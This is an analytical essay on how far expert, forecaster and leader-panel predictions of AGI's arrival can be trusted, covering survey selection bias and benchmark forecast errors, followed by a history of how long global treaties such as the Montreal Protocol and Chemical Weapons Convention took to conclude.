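Most of LEAP's questions resolve in 2030 or later, but a few early results have come in. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well the best AI system would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that recent results suggest its median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

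According to a comment beneath the announcement, this result is less dramatic than it looks. A score of 33% means GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the problems AI systems had already solved. The forecast was too low, but each problem counts for almost seven percentage points.

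In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three difficulty tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Only 23% expected a score of 90% or more. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared that tier saturated. LEAP did not ask about the fourth tier, but a system that scores that high on the hardest problems is unlikely to score only 75% on the easier ones. In the forecasters' defense, the original problem set was faulty. In June 2026 Epoch AI published an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so a perfect system might have scored well below 100% on the version the experts had in mind.

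The forecast for METR's measure also looks low, although it has not resolved. In the April and May wave, experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos, with more than seven months of the year left.

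These examples don't fully measure the panels' accuracy because, as with the AI Impacts milestones, it takes longer to show that a forecast expected too much progress than too little. LEAP's experts also expect that by 2030 AI will assist with 18% of American working hours and autonomous vehicles will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips. If those forecasts are too high, it will take years to find out.

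### Do errors about benchmarks mean that AGI will come sooner?

The errors would carry over to the AGI forecast if their cause also affects that forecast. The most obvious possible cause is that experts underestimate how quickly general-purpose models improve. Mathematics, programming and reading also make up a large part of the non-physical work in LEAP's definition, so someone whose forecasts for all three are years too late is probably too late on AGI as well.

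It is much harder to estimate how much earlier the experts' dates should be. If experts are always five years behind, their conditional date of 2050 should be 2045. If AI advances twice as fast as they expect, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 become 12, and the date should be 2038. The benchmark results don't show which correction is right, because errors in forecasts made a few months or years ahead are weak evidence of how errors grow over decades. The experts may also have made part of the correction already, since by April 2026 anyone on the panel could have read about the Olympiad medals and the institute's report on the earlier errors. In that case, subtracting more years for the same errors would count them twice.

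It also makes sense that AI might beat benchmarks quickly but take longer to reach AGI. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so AI companies can work towards it. LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to beat most professionals in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever occupation takes AI longest to master. Excelling at mathematics does not bring that date forward if the obstacle is, say, managing a two-year building project.

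LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of them doubted the win would mean much. Their objections were that the human score to beat dates from 2024, that many of the questions concern weather, sport or finance, where AI benefits from having more data, and that with new systems tested every two weeks, one might eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the objections are specific and seem reasonable.

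The tournament is the only direct test of whether people who forecast accurately in the short run also have better long-run views. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate. The test used only 38 questions and concerned risks by 2100, not AGI dates. Still, the result weakens the case for identifying LEAP's best short-term forecasters and adopting their date for AGI.

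On balance, the panels' record suggests that LEAP's dates are more likely to be too late than too early, but it doesn't show what the dates should be instead. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to a mathematical milestone that AI reached three years later, so the 20% overall chance of AGI by 2039 could easily be too low as well. That figure matters much more than the median for judging whether a treaty that entered into force in the late 2030s would come before AGI.

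### The Metaculus dates

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who registers, and forecasters can change their answers at any time. Its two well-known questions on AGI each list tests that an AI system must pass. The question on "weakly general" AI requires one system that can hold a convincing conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an Atari game, among other things. The question on the "first general AI system" adds a two-hour adversarial Turing test and the ability to assemble a complicated model car.

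| Question | Median date in October 2022 | Median date in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | 2028 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | 2040 | October 2032 |

The 2022 dates come from Hadshar and the 2026 dates from Metaculus's list of AGI questions. The forecast for the easier milestone has stayed at 2028 for almost four years, so forecasters now expect it in about two years instead of about six. The forecast for the harder one has moved roughly eight years earlier, shrinking the gap between the two from about 12 years to about four. Two readings so far apart don't show how much of this change happened in 2025 and 2026, or whether the date sometimes moved later. They also don't show whether forecasters changed their minds or the group itself changed, because many of the roughly 1,900 people behind the 2026 date may not have been forecasting in 2022.

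The Metaculus date for general AI is about 18 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional date. Some of that gap must come from the definitions. The Metaculus definition requires a single system that passes a handful of tests, while LEAP's requires one that beats 90% of professionals in every desk job at a limited cost. The Metaculus definition is stricter only in requiring some physical skill. Metaculus forecasters are also volunteers interested in the subject, and many probably started out expecting AGI early.

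The benchmark errors are more relevant to the Metaculus questions than to LEAP's, because the Metaculus questions rely on lists of tests, which are much like benchmarks. If AI keeps passing tests sooner than people expect, it could reach the Metaculus milestones before 2032 and still be years away from beating most professionals in every occupation.

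## How far can a self-selected panel of leaders be trusted?

Like Metaculus, leader panels can attract people who already expected AGI soon, and this is easier to overlook when the members are famous. Such panels can provide good arguments, but their median date is a poor guide because it depends heavily on which circle the organisers recruited from.

Five things can bias a leader panel. Organisers may invite people whose views they already know and share. Of those invited, people who take the question seriously are more likely to accept, which is self-selection in the strict sense. Organisers may fill gaps with public statements, as the Millennium Project did for more than half of its 55 leaders, and people who expect AGI soon probably talk about it publicly more often. Members may gain money or influence from a particular answer. They may copy one another, so that fifty answers reflect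 only a handful of independent judgements.

A larger panel would fix none of these problems if the organisers recruited it in the same way, because a larger size reduces only chance error. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, half of whom expect AGI in 5 years and half in 25, and the organisers invite them all. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second accept, the panel has 300 people from the first group and 50 from the second. About 86% of the panel then expects AGI in 5 years, although the field is evenly divided.

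In a field of 10,000, the same acceptance rates would produce a panel of 3,500, and the share would still be 86%. Its margin of error would fall from about four percentage points to about one, so the result would look more reliable but would be just as wrong. The response rate would not reveal the problem either, since it is 35% in this example, more than twice what AI Impacts achieved in 2023.

### The AI safety leaders of February 2026

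A recent example is a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on risks that could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The organisers ran the survey in February, and 59 attendees agreed to share their answers publicly. The published results therefore cover only people the organisers invited who answered the survey and consented to publication.

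The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Machines had to be able to do each of these jobs better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were to estimate when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. The definition resembles HLMI, except that machines may be unable to do almost a tenth of jobs. Several attendees said they gave later dates because it includes physical work. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

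The median attendee gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and all of them fell between 2027 and 2045. Among the 48 people who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median answer was 2030.

These answers are much closer together than the HLMI dates that AI Impacts collected in 2023, which were spread over decades. One commenter on the summit results thought the definition explained much of the difference, because "every task" could include a few hard ones that take decades. The 2018 conference survey supports this, since raising the requirement for a single system from 90% of human tasks to 99% added 17.5 years to the median. Another commenter thought the main cause was that the two surveys covered different people. Both are probably right, but nobody has asked the two groups the same question.

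People can agree closely on a forecast even when each of them is very unsure. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published their own ranges for the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, but it would still be a serious mistake to treat 2031 to 2036 as the uncertainty in the summit forecast.

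Much of the criticism concerned who was invited. One critic wrote that the organisers had invited people partly for their beliefs, asked them to read memos by central figures in the same circle, polled them, and presented the result as agreement among leaders. The critic guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The person who ran the survey replied that some selection was fair for a meeting about existential risk. Some people had answered after reading the memos, but many had probably done so before, and attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent.

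The complaint about memos applies mainly to the part of the survey about resources. Several popular memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that work. The critic did not point to any memo that promoted a date for AGI. The organisers could measure the memos' influence by comparing answers submitted before people read the memos with those submitted afterwards.

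Another critic listed five schools of thought that a meeting like this might leave out, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought the summit had decent representation from about two and a half of them. The critic proposed checking whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest opponents of the consensus. That is a better test than counting affiliations, because people from many different institutions can all agree.

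Another objection was that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The survey gives this some support, because attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment (a weak correlation of −0.25). Choosing people for their concern about AI would therefore also tend to select people who expect AGI sooner. The correlation may be stronger in the wider field, because the summit included few unconcerned people.

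Selection could account for most of the nine years between the summit's 2033 date and the 2042 date from AI Impacts, or only a small part, because other differences would also make the summit's date earlier. The summit used an easier definition, its attendees had seen another 14 months of progress, and all of them had to name a year, the format that produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts survey.

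### What happens at AGI conferences

Surveys at AGI conferences show a similar tilt. In 2009 Ben Goertzel, later one of the Millennium Project's 55 leaders, and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the participants' median dates for AI passing a Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Some participants asked which version of the test the question meant, and the organisers encouraged them to think of an hour's conversation instead of five minutes.

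*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) calls the 21 people surveyed "leading specialists". They included four faculty members, six PhD students and a patent attorney, and all but four were doing AI research. They knew the subject, but AI Impacts warns that people at conferences like the one where they were surveyed are probably highly selected for optimism about how soon AGI will arrive.

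Prominent AI researchers do not always predict early dates. In 2006 many of them attended a conference at Dartmouth College, including all the surviving participants in the 1956 meeting there that launched the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that, of 123 attendees who answered a question about when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said it would never happen. The people polled in 2009 were asked an easier question, but they had also chosen to attend a meeting about building AGI.

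Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take a survey in 2012 and 2013. The survey used their easier definition of HLMI, which requires mastering only most professions.

| Group | People invited | Replied | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 |
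| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 10% | 2050 |

AGI conference attendees gave the earliest date and were also the most likely to reply, making up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the 170 replies. The published median for all respondents was 2040, the same as theirs, although the other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. Enthusiasm for AGI may not be the only reason they replied. They also knew who was asking, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted their conferences and announced the survey there.

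Uneven reply rates between groups changed the overall estimate only modestly. The average of the four group medians is about 2045 when each group is weighted by its replies, and about 2048 when weighted by its invitations. This reweighting does not correct for selection within a group, which could be a larger problem among the Greek researchers, 90% of whom did not reply.

Selection within a group can happen when members refuse to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, had given a keynote at the philosophy conference. He told Müller and Bostrom that he would not answer "such a biased questionnaire" and that it was a waste of time. He would presumably have given a very late date or answered "never".

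Müller and Bostrom then randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. The two highly cited authors gave earlier dates than was typical for their group, and the third person's date fell between the group's median and its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but they acknowledged that three people were too few to be confident. People as opposed as Dreyfus would be among the 25 who still did not reply.

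The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues removed one source of bias by approaching attendees at random. Even so, 51% of the people who gave an email address at a conference on human-level AI completed the survey, compared with 38% at two general AI conferences. The human-level AI group expected every milestone sooner and gave narrower ranges. After adjustment for job, region and gender, they expected a single system able to do 90% of human tasks in about half the time the other group did.

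A broader panel of prominent people was much more evenly split. In autumn 2023 Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, canvassed technology experts and analysts. Of the 328 who answered at least one question, 231 answered those on AGI. Asked how likely it was that there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, 45% said somewhat or very likely, 49% said somewhat or very unlikely, and 6% did not know.

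This canvass also polled a panel of leaders, so the even split does not show what experts in general thought. The question was strict, too, because it required scientific consensus. Still, 73% at the summit gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2035, and the difference between the two results shows how much the answer can depend on the panel, the year and the question.

### Do experts' dates differ from other people's?

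AGI specialists may give earlier dates because they know more. AI Impacts instead suggests that people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to specialise in AGI, just as optimists are more likely to enter AI research. The specialists' dates would then be earlier even if they had learned nothing about timing from their training.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted public predictions by the speaker's occupation. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for AGI researchers (13 predictions), 2051 for other AI researchers (16), 2031 for futurists (6) and 2101 for everyone else (6). These samples are small. The order fits the theory about optimism, but AI Impacts concedes that it cannot rule out expertise as the cause.

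A collection of public statements can therefore be biased even if the collector copies each one accurately. AGI researchers supplied 13 of those 41 statements, nearly a third, though they were a small minority of AI researchers. The collection may also count a leader ten times for repeating a prediction in ten interviews, and it omits leaders who have never given a date.

The best-known analysis of such statements contains an important error. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared 95 predictions, 62 supposedly by experts and 33 by non-experts, and concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather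 than a model or an argument.

An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted a researcher as an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but Sarma and colleagues cited the original finding in their 2026 RAND review as evidence against expert forecasts.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the speaker's field. Of the predictions by AGI researchers, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who worked in neither AI nor futurism. Half of that last group's predictions put it more than 75 years away. The groups seem to differ, but the samples are small, and the difference does not show which group is more accurate.

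Results also depend on which non-experts a survey includes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh in which two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for human-level AI, while readers of an article about a poker-playing program gave 2039. The readers expected it sooner than the experts did, the reverse of the pattern in the collected statements. But these readers were volunteers too, and people who read about AI for pleasure may be unusually optimistic.

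Armstrong and Sotala also argue, without relying on the faulty column, that experts tend to judge well when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody has had such practice at predicting when AGI will arrive.

Turning remarks into data also takes a lot of judgement. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range. Under that rule, a leader's remark in 2020 that AGI would arrive "within thirty years" could be recorded as 2050 if read as a deadline, or 2035 if read as a range. Anyone who assembles a panel from interviews and blog posts faces the same problem.

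### What company leaders know and what they stand to gain

The heads of AI companies can more credibly claim special knowledge than most leaders, because they see systems before the public does. For example, an unreleased model wrote OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, so anyone judging progress only by released systems had outdated information. Outside forecasters have also underestimated progress on several benchmarks, which suggests that the views of people who expected faster progress should be considered.

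The optimists of 2009 gave 2030 as their median date for AI passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, according to Müller and Bostrom. AI has already reached Olympiad gold-medal standard in mathematics, so it can presumably pass a primary school exam now. A panel selected for optimism can therefore still be too pessimistic, although success on exams is weaker evidence about AGI.

But seeing an unreleased model mostly helps with predicting the next year or two. If AGI depends on several advances that nobody has made yet, a chief executive may know little more than an outside researcher about how long they will take. A company head's inside knowledge therefore deserves considerable weight in forecasts of next year's systems, but much less in forecasts for 2035.

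There is also little evidence that working in industry leads people to expect AGI soon. The company staff on LEAP gave much the same forecasts as its other experts, though few of those staff worked at the leading laboratories. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.86, industry staff 2.93 and academics 3.18.

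On that question, industry staff were much closer to academics than to safety researchers. The comparison is rough, because the sample included only about 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship. Field also defined AGI demandingly, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Someone can expect AGI soon without worrying about it. The result mainly shows that choosing safety researchers to represent "AI experts" would make the panel much more worried.

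Company leaders also have reasons to give early dates, which can attract investors and staff and make the company seem more important to governments. Political incentives can favor early or late dates. A leader who wants government support can say that AGI is close and a rival country must not get there first, while one who wants to avoid regulation can say that AGI is too distant to need new laws.

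Like company heads, safety organisations and treaty campaigners have something to gain if AGI seems close, because they may find it easier to raise money. But the leaders of AI companies and safety organisations would tend to give early dates even if they all answered honestly, because someone who expects AGI in three years is more likely to found such an organisation than someone who expects it in fifty.

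A prediction deserves more weight if the speaker would lose something by being wrong. Dario Amodei's "as early as 2026" is hard to refute because it allows for a later date. Armstrong and Sotala discuss another safe choice, a date 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to make someone's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their career. A company head would take a bigger risk by giving a probability and a deadline two years away, or by telling investors that AGI would take longer than they hoped.

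### How far panel members copy one another

Few people can work out a date for AGI from scratch, so it is reasonable for them to rely on someone who has studied the question. This becomes a problem when an organiser counts the borrowed answers as separate evidence. In October 2022, 91 readers of two online forums where people discuss AI risk said whose views they relied on for AGI dates. They most often named themselves and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. One person who discussed the results admitted that even their own view was largely shaped by what Cotra and Kokotajlo had said.

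A simple formula shows how much copying can matter. If the errors of any two panel members have a correlation of ρ, then n members provide as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. With a correlation of 0.25, a panel of 59 is worth about 3.8 independent people. Doubling it to 118 raises that to 3.9, and no number of additional members could take it past four. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI dates, so 0.25 is only an illustration, but even moderate copying removes most of the benefit of a large panel.

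The formula also shows why inviting one person from a different school of thought may help more than inviting ten from the same one. Anonymity in a Delphi study cannot solve the problem, because members may have read the same forecasts before the study began.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends that people who give a date name the forecasters they rely on, and that people who ask for a date also ask how it was reached. One forecaster quoted in *broad timelines* usually gives probabilities closer to their own independent view, so that people don't just keep repeating one another. Taking other people's views into account would make this forecaster's range slightly wider and the median later. A panel could ask each member for both an independent estimate and one that takes other people's views into account.

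### Making a leader panel more reliable

Organisers should first define the population the panel is meant to represent. "Leaders in AI" is too vague, because nobody can list them all. "The heads of research at the ten companies that spend most on training AI" is a small group, but organisers can invite every member and report how many replied.

They should then publish how many people they invited, how many answered and how many allowed publication. AI Impacts lists response rates for several large surveys of AI researchers. The lower the response rate, the further a result could be from the view of the whole field, although a low rate does not prove the result wrong. In the example with 1,000 experts, 35% replied and 86% of those held the short view. If we knew nothing about the rest, we could conclude only that between 30% and 95% of the field held it. If 90% had replied and the same share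 of them held the short view, the range would be 77% to 87%.

Comparing early and late respondents can show the direction of the bias. Suppose the organisers in the example send a reminder to everyone who did not reply, and people accept at the same rates as before, 60% of those with the short view and 10% of those with the long one. The reminder brings in 120 people with the short view and 45 with the long one, so 73% of the late respondents hold the short view, compared with 86% of the early ones. The drop suggests that people who still have not replied are more sceptical. The organisers would still not know that the true figure is 50%, and they would see no drop at all if every sceptic refused both times, as Dreyfus might have.

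Weighting can correct for differences the organisers know about, such as employer, field or country. If they knew that 60% of one group and 10% of the other had accepted, they could give each person in the second group six times as much weight and recover the even split. But they don't know the opinions of people who refused, so they have to weight by other characteristics and hope these capture the difference. The checks by AI Impacts have the same limitation.

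Disclosure would help readers judge whether incentives or copying had influenced the estimates. Panel members could state who employs them, whether they own shares in an AI company, who funds their organisation and whose forecasts they rely on. The organisers could then report separate medians for members with and without a financial interest. If the medians were similar, financial bias would be less of a concern, although both groups might still have copied their dates from the same source.

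Even with these measures, a few dozen prominent people would not be a representative sample, but the panel could still be useful. A good argument is worth considering even if only one member makes it. Comments at the summit about physical work suggest that future surveys should ask about desk jobs separately. In the survey, attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing AI systems from taking control, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. This difference in timelines helps explain a disagreement about priorities, even if the median date is too early.

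Leaders can also report what they intend to do. If several company heads say they plan to train much larger systems next year, that is useful evidence because they control the budgets. A panel of leaders can show that some well-informed people take early AGI seriously, which is enough for Glenn's argument. However, finding out how many experts agree requires a survey of a defined population.

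## How long have global treaties taken?

Nobody can yet check a predicted date for AGI, but there are records of how long hundreds of past treaties took. In the eight cases below, negotiators took 2.4 to 12.5 years to go from a mandate to an agreed text. Four of these treaties have entered into force, 3.8 to 17.1 years after the mandate. The other four have not, including one that has been pending since 1996.

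| Treaty | Mandate | Adopted | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nov 1965 | Jun 1968 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | Sep 1992 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Mar 1985 | Sep 1987 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Aug 1993 | Sep 1996 | Sep 1996 | No |
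| High seas biodiversity agreement | Dec 2017 | Jun 2023 | Sep 2023 | Jan 2026 |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | Dec 2019 | Dec 2024 | Oct 2025 | No |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | Not yet | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Jan 2022 | May 2024 | Sep 2024 | No |

The treaties listed here are famous arms control treaties, an environmental success and some recent attempts at worldwide rules, so their average is not a guide to treaties in general. Choosing the mandate date also takes some judgement. For example, the 1980 mandate for the Chemical Weapons Convention only set up a working group to identify the issues, and the group could not start negotiating a full text until 1984.

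### The treaties still waiting in late 2026

More than 150 countries negotiated the UN Cybercrime Convention, according to La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatures and three ratifications, and that the United States had not signed. Vietnam was the third to ratify, in April, and no other country did so in the next seven months. States also have yet to settle how the convention's governing conference will work. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a January 2026 session that failed to agree on rules of procedure, mainly because of a dispute over the role of non-governmental groups.

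Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the medical products that companies develop from them. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries want laboratories to share samples and genetic data quickly so that scientists can develop vaccines. Poorer countries, which got few vaccines early in the Covid pandemic, want a guarantee that they will receive the products in return.

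No country can sign the treaty until the annex is ready, so the headline is wrong to call it signed. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new one. Even if they meet it, the first signatures will come about five and a half years after the mandate, so the 3.5 years to adoption understates how long the process takes.

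The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, negotiated its AI convention with the European Union and 11 outside countries. Any country may join. The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, including three from member countries. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The convention still needs four more ratifications, including three from member countries, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

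### How the starting point changes the answer

The next table gives the number of years from the mandate, then from an earlier date that is also a reasonable starting point. A plus sign means the treaty was still not in force when last checked in autumn 2026.

| Treaty | Mandate to adoption | Mandate to entry into force | Earlier starting point | To adoption | To entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
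| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2.6 | 4.3 | Ireland's first proposal at the UN, 1958 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12.5 | 17.1 | Geneva disarmament talks take up the subject, 1968 | 24 | 29 |
| Montreal Protocol | 2.5 | 3.8 | Work begins on an ozone convention, 1981 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Test-Ban Treaty | 3.1 | 33+ | India calls for a halt to testing, 1954 | 42 | 72+ |
| High seas agreement | 5.5 | 8.1 | UN working group on the subject, 2004 | 18.6 | 21.2 |
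| Cybercrime Convention | 5.0 | 6.9+ | Russia circulates a draft, 2017 | 7.2 | 9.1+ |
| Pandemic Agreement | 3.5 | 4.9+ | The EU's Charles Michel proposes a treaty, 2020 | 4.5 | 6.0+ |
| AI convention | 2.4 | 4.8+ | Committee begins a feasibility study, 2019 | 4.7 | 7.1+ |

For three of the eight treaties, counting from the earlier start adds more than a decade. The choice of start can easily cause confusion, as descriptions of the high seas agreement show. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* reports "nearly two decades of talks", which matches a count from 2004. Chronicle India's *Global High Seas Biodiversity Treaty (BBNJ) Comes into Force* gives 15 years. The UN General Assembly decided to develop a binding agreement in June 2015, exactly eight years before its adoption, and decided in December 2017 to call the conference that negotiated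 it. The treaty therefore took five and a half years, eight years or nearly nineteen, depending on which start is used.

Counting from the mandate leaves out the time it takes to get one, which matters for AGI because it has no mandate yet. But counting from the first proposal includes years when hardly anyone was working on the treaty, as the 42-year count for the test ban does. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention took as long from mandate to adoption as the ten-year minimum in Glenn's estimate, although his estimate also included ratification and a working governance system.

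### A fast case: the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The UN Environment Programme started work on a treaty in 1981. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to research and cooperation and set out how they could add protocols later. It did not limit CFCs because governments could not agree on limits. The conference that adopted the convention asked the Environment Programme to begin work on a CFC protocol, with 1987 as the target.

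Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Formal talks opened in December 1986 and ended nine months later in Montreal with an agreement to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

The problem was unusually manageable. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and governments could follow production and trade without sending inspectors into military sites. The United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1986 the main American industry group accepted international limits, which it preferred to strict rules for American companies alone. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. The parties also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

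The protocol needed just 11 ratifications, but those countries had to account for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so the biggest users had to join and no single small country could block it. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. The parties could then vote to tighten the existing limits without another round of ratification, which let them start with a modest treaty and strengthen it as substitutes for CFCs appeared.

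States adopted the Montreal Protocol 2.5 years after the Vienna Convention, which gave negotiators a framework. Measured from 1981, when they had no framework, adoption took 6.3 years. The longer figure is the better comparison for negotiators who start without a framework.

### A slow case: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. Disarmament negotiators in Geneva took up a fuller ban in 1968. They soon separated out biological weapons, which armies found less useful. Britain submitted a draft ban on biological weapons in July 1969, and the General Assembly endorsed a convention in December 1971, less than two and a half years later. The convention has never had an inspection system.

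The same forum took another two decades to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons, largely because compliance was hard to verify. Many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so inspectors would have to visit civilian factories as well as army depots. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at short notice that countries could not refuse. The Soviet Union did not accept mandatory inspections of this kind until 1987.

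Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets. Governments tried out inspections at working plants and brought the industry into the discussions, including at a large conference in Canberra in 1989. The United States wanted to keep a small stockpile until every country that could make chemical weapons had joined, and gave up this demand only in 1991. By then the Cold War was over, and Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s had made the danger hard to ignore.

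Negotiators adopted the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992. It was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States ratified four days before that date and Russia about six months after it. A preparatory commission had been recruiting and training inspectors since 1993, so inspections began within weeks. Destroying all the declared stockpiles took until 2023.

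### What made some treaties faster

Verification can take less than 12 years to negotiate. The text of the Test-Ban Treaty, which has a worldwide monitoring system, took only about three. The diplomats did not have to wait for the science because seismologists from many countries had been working on how to detect underground explosions since 1976. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. In both cases, much of the technical or institutional work came before the negotiating mandate, just as the Vienna Convention came before the mandate for the Montreal Protocol.

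Agreement between the most powerful states can matter more than the number of countries negotiating. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, and the General Assembly endorsed a revised version within ten months. Both countries wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their own. Their goals differed more on a chemical weapons ban, which would also apply to them.

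The number of ratifications a treaty requires is a poor predictor of how long it takes to enter into force. The high seas agreement needed 60 ratifications and got them within two years of opening for signature, while the AI convention needs five and has one after two years. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a list of 50 treaties, includes the UN climate convention, which needed 50 ratifications and entered into force 1.9 years after adoption, and a convention on underwater cultural heritage, which needed 20 and took 7.2 years.

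It matters much more whether the text names particular states. The Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 listed countries to ratify, chosen because they had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Even if each had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify is 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41%. In September 2026 nine of these ratifications were still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The nine countries are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga signed and ratified on a single day in July 2026, but this brought the treaty no closer to entering into force because Tonga is not on the list.

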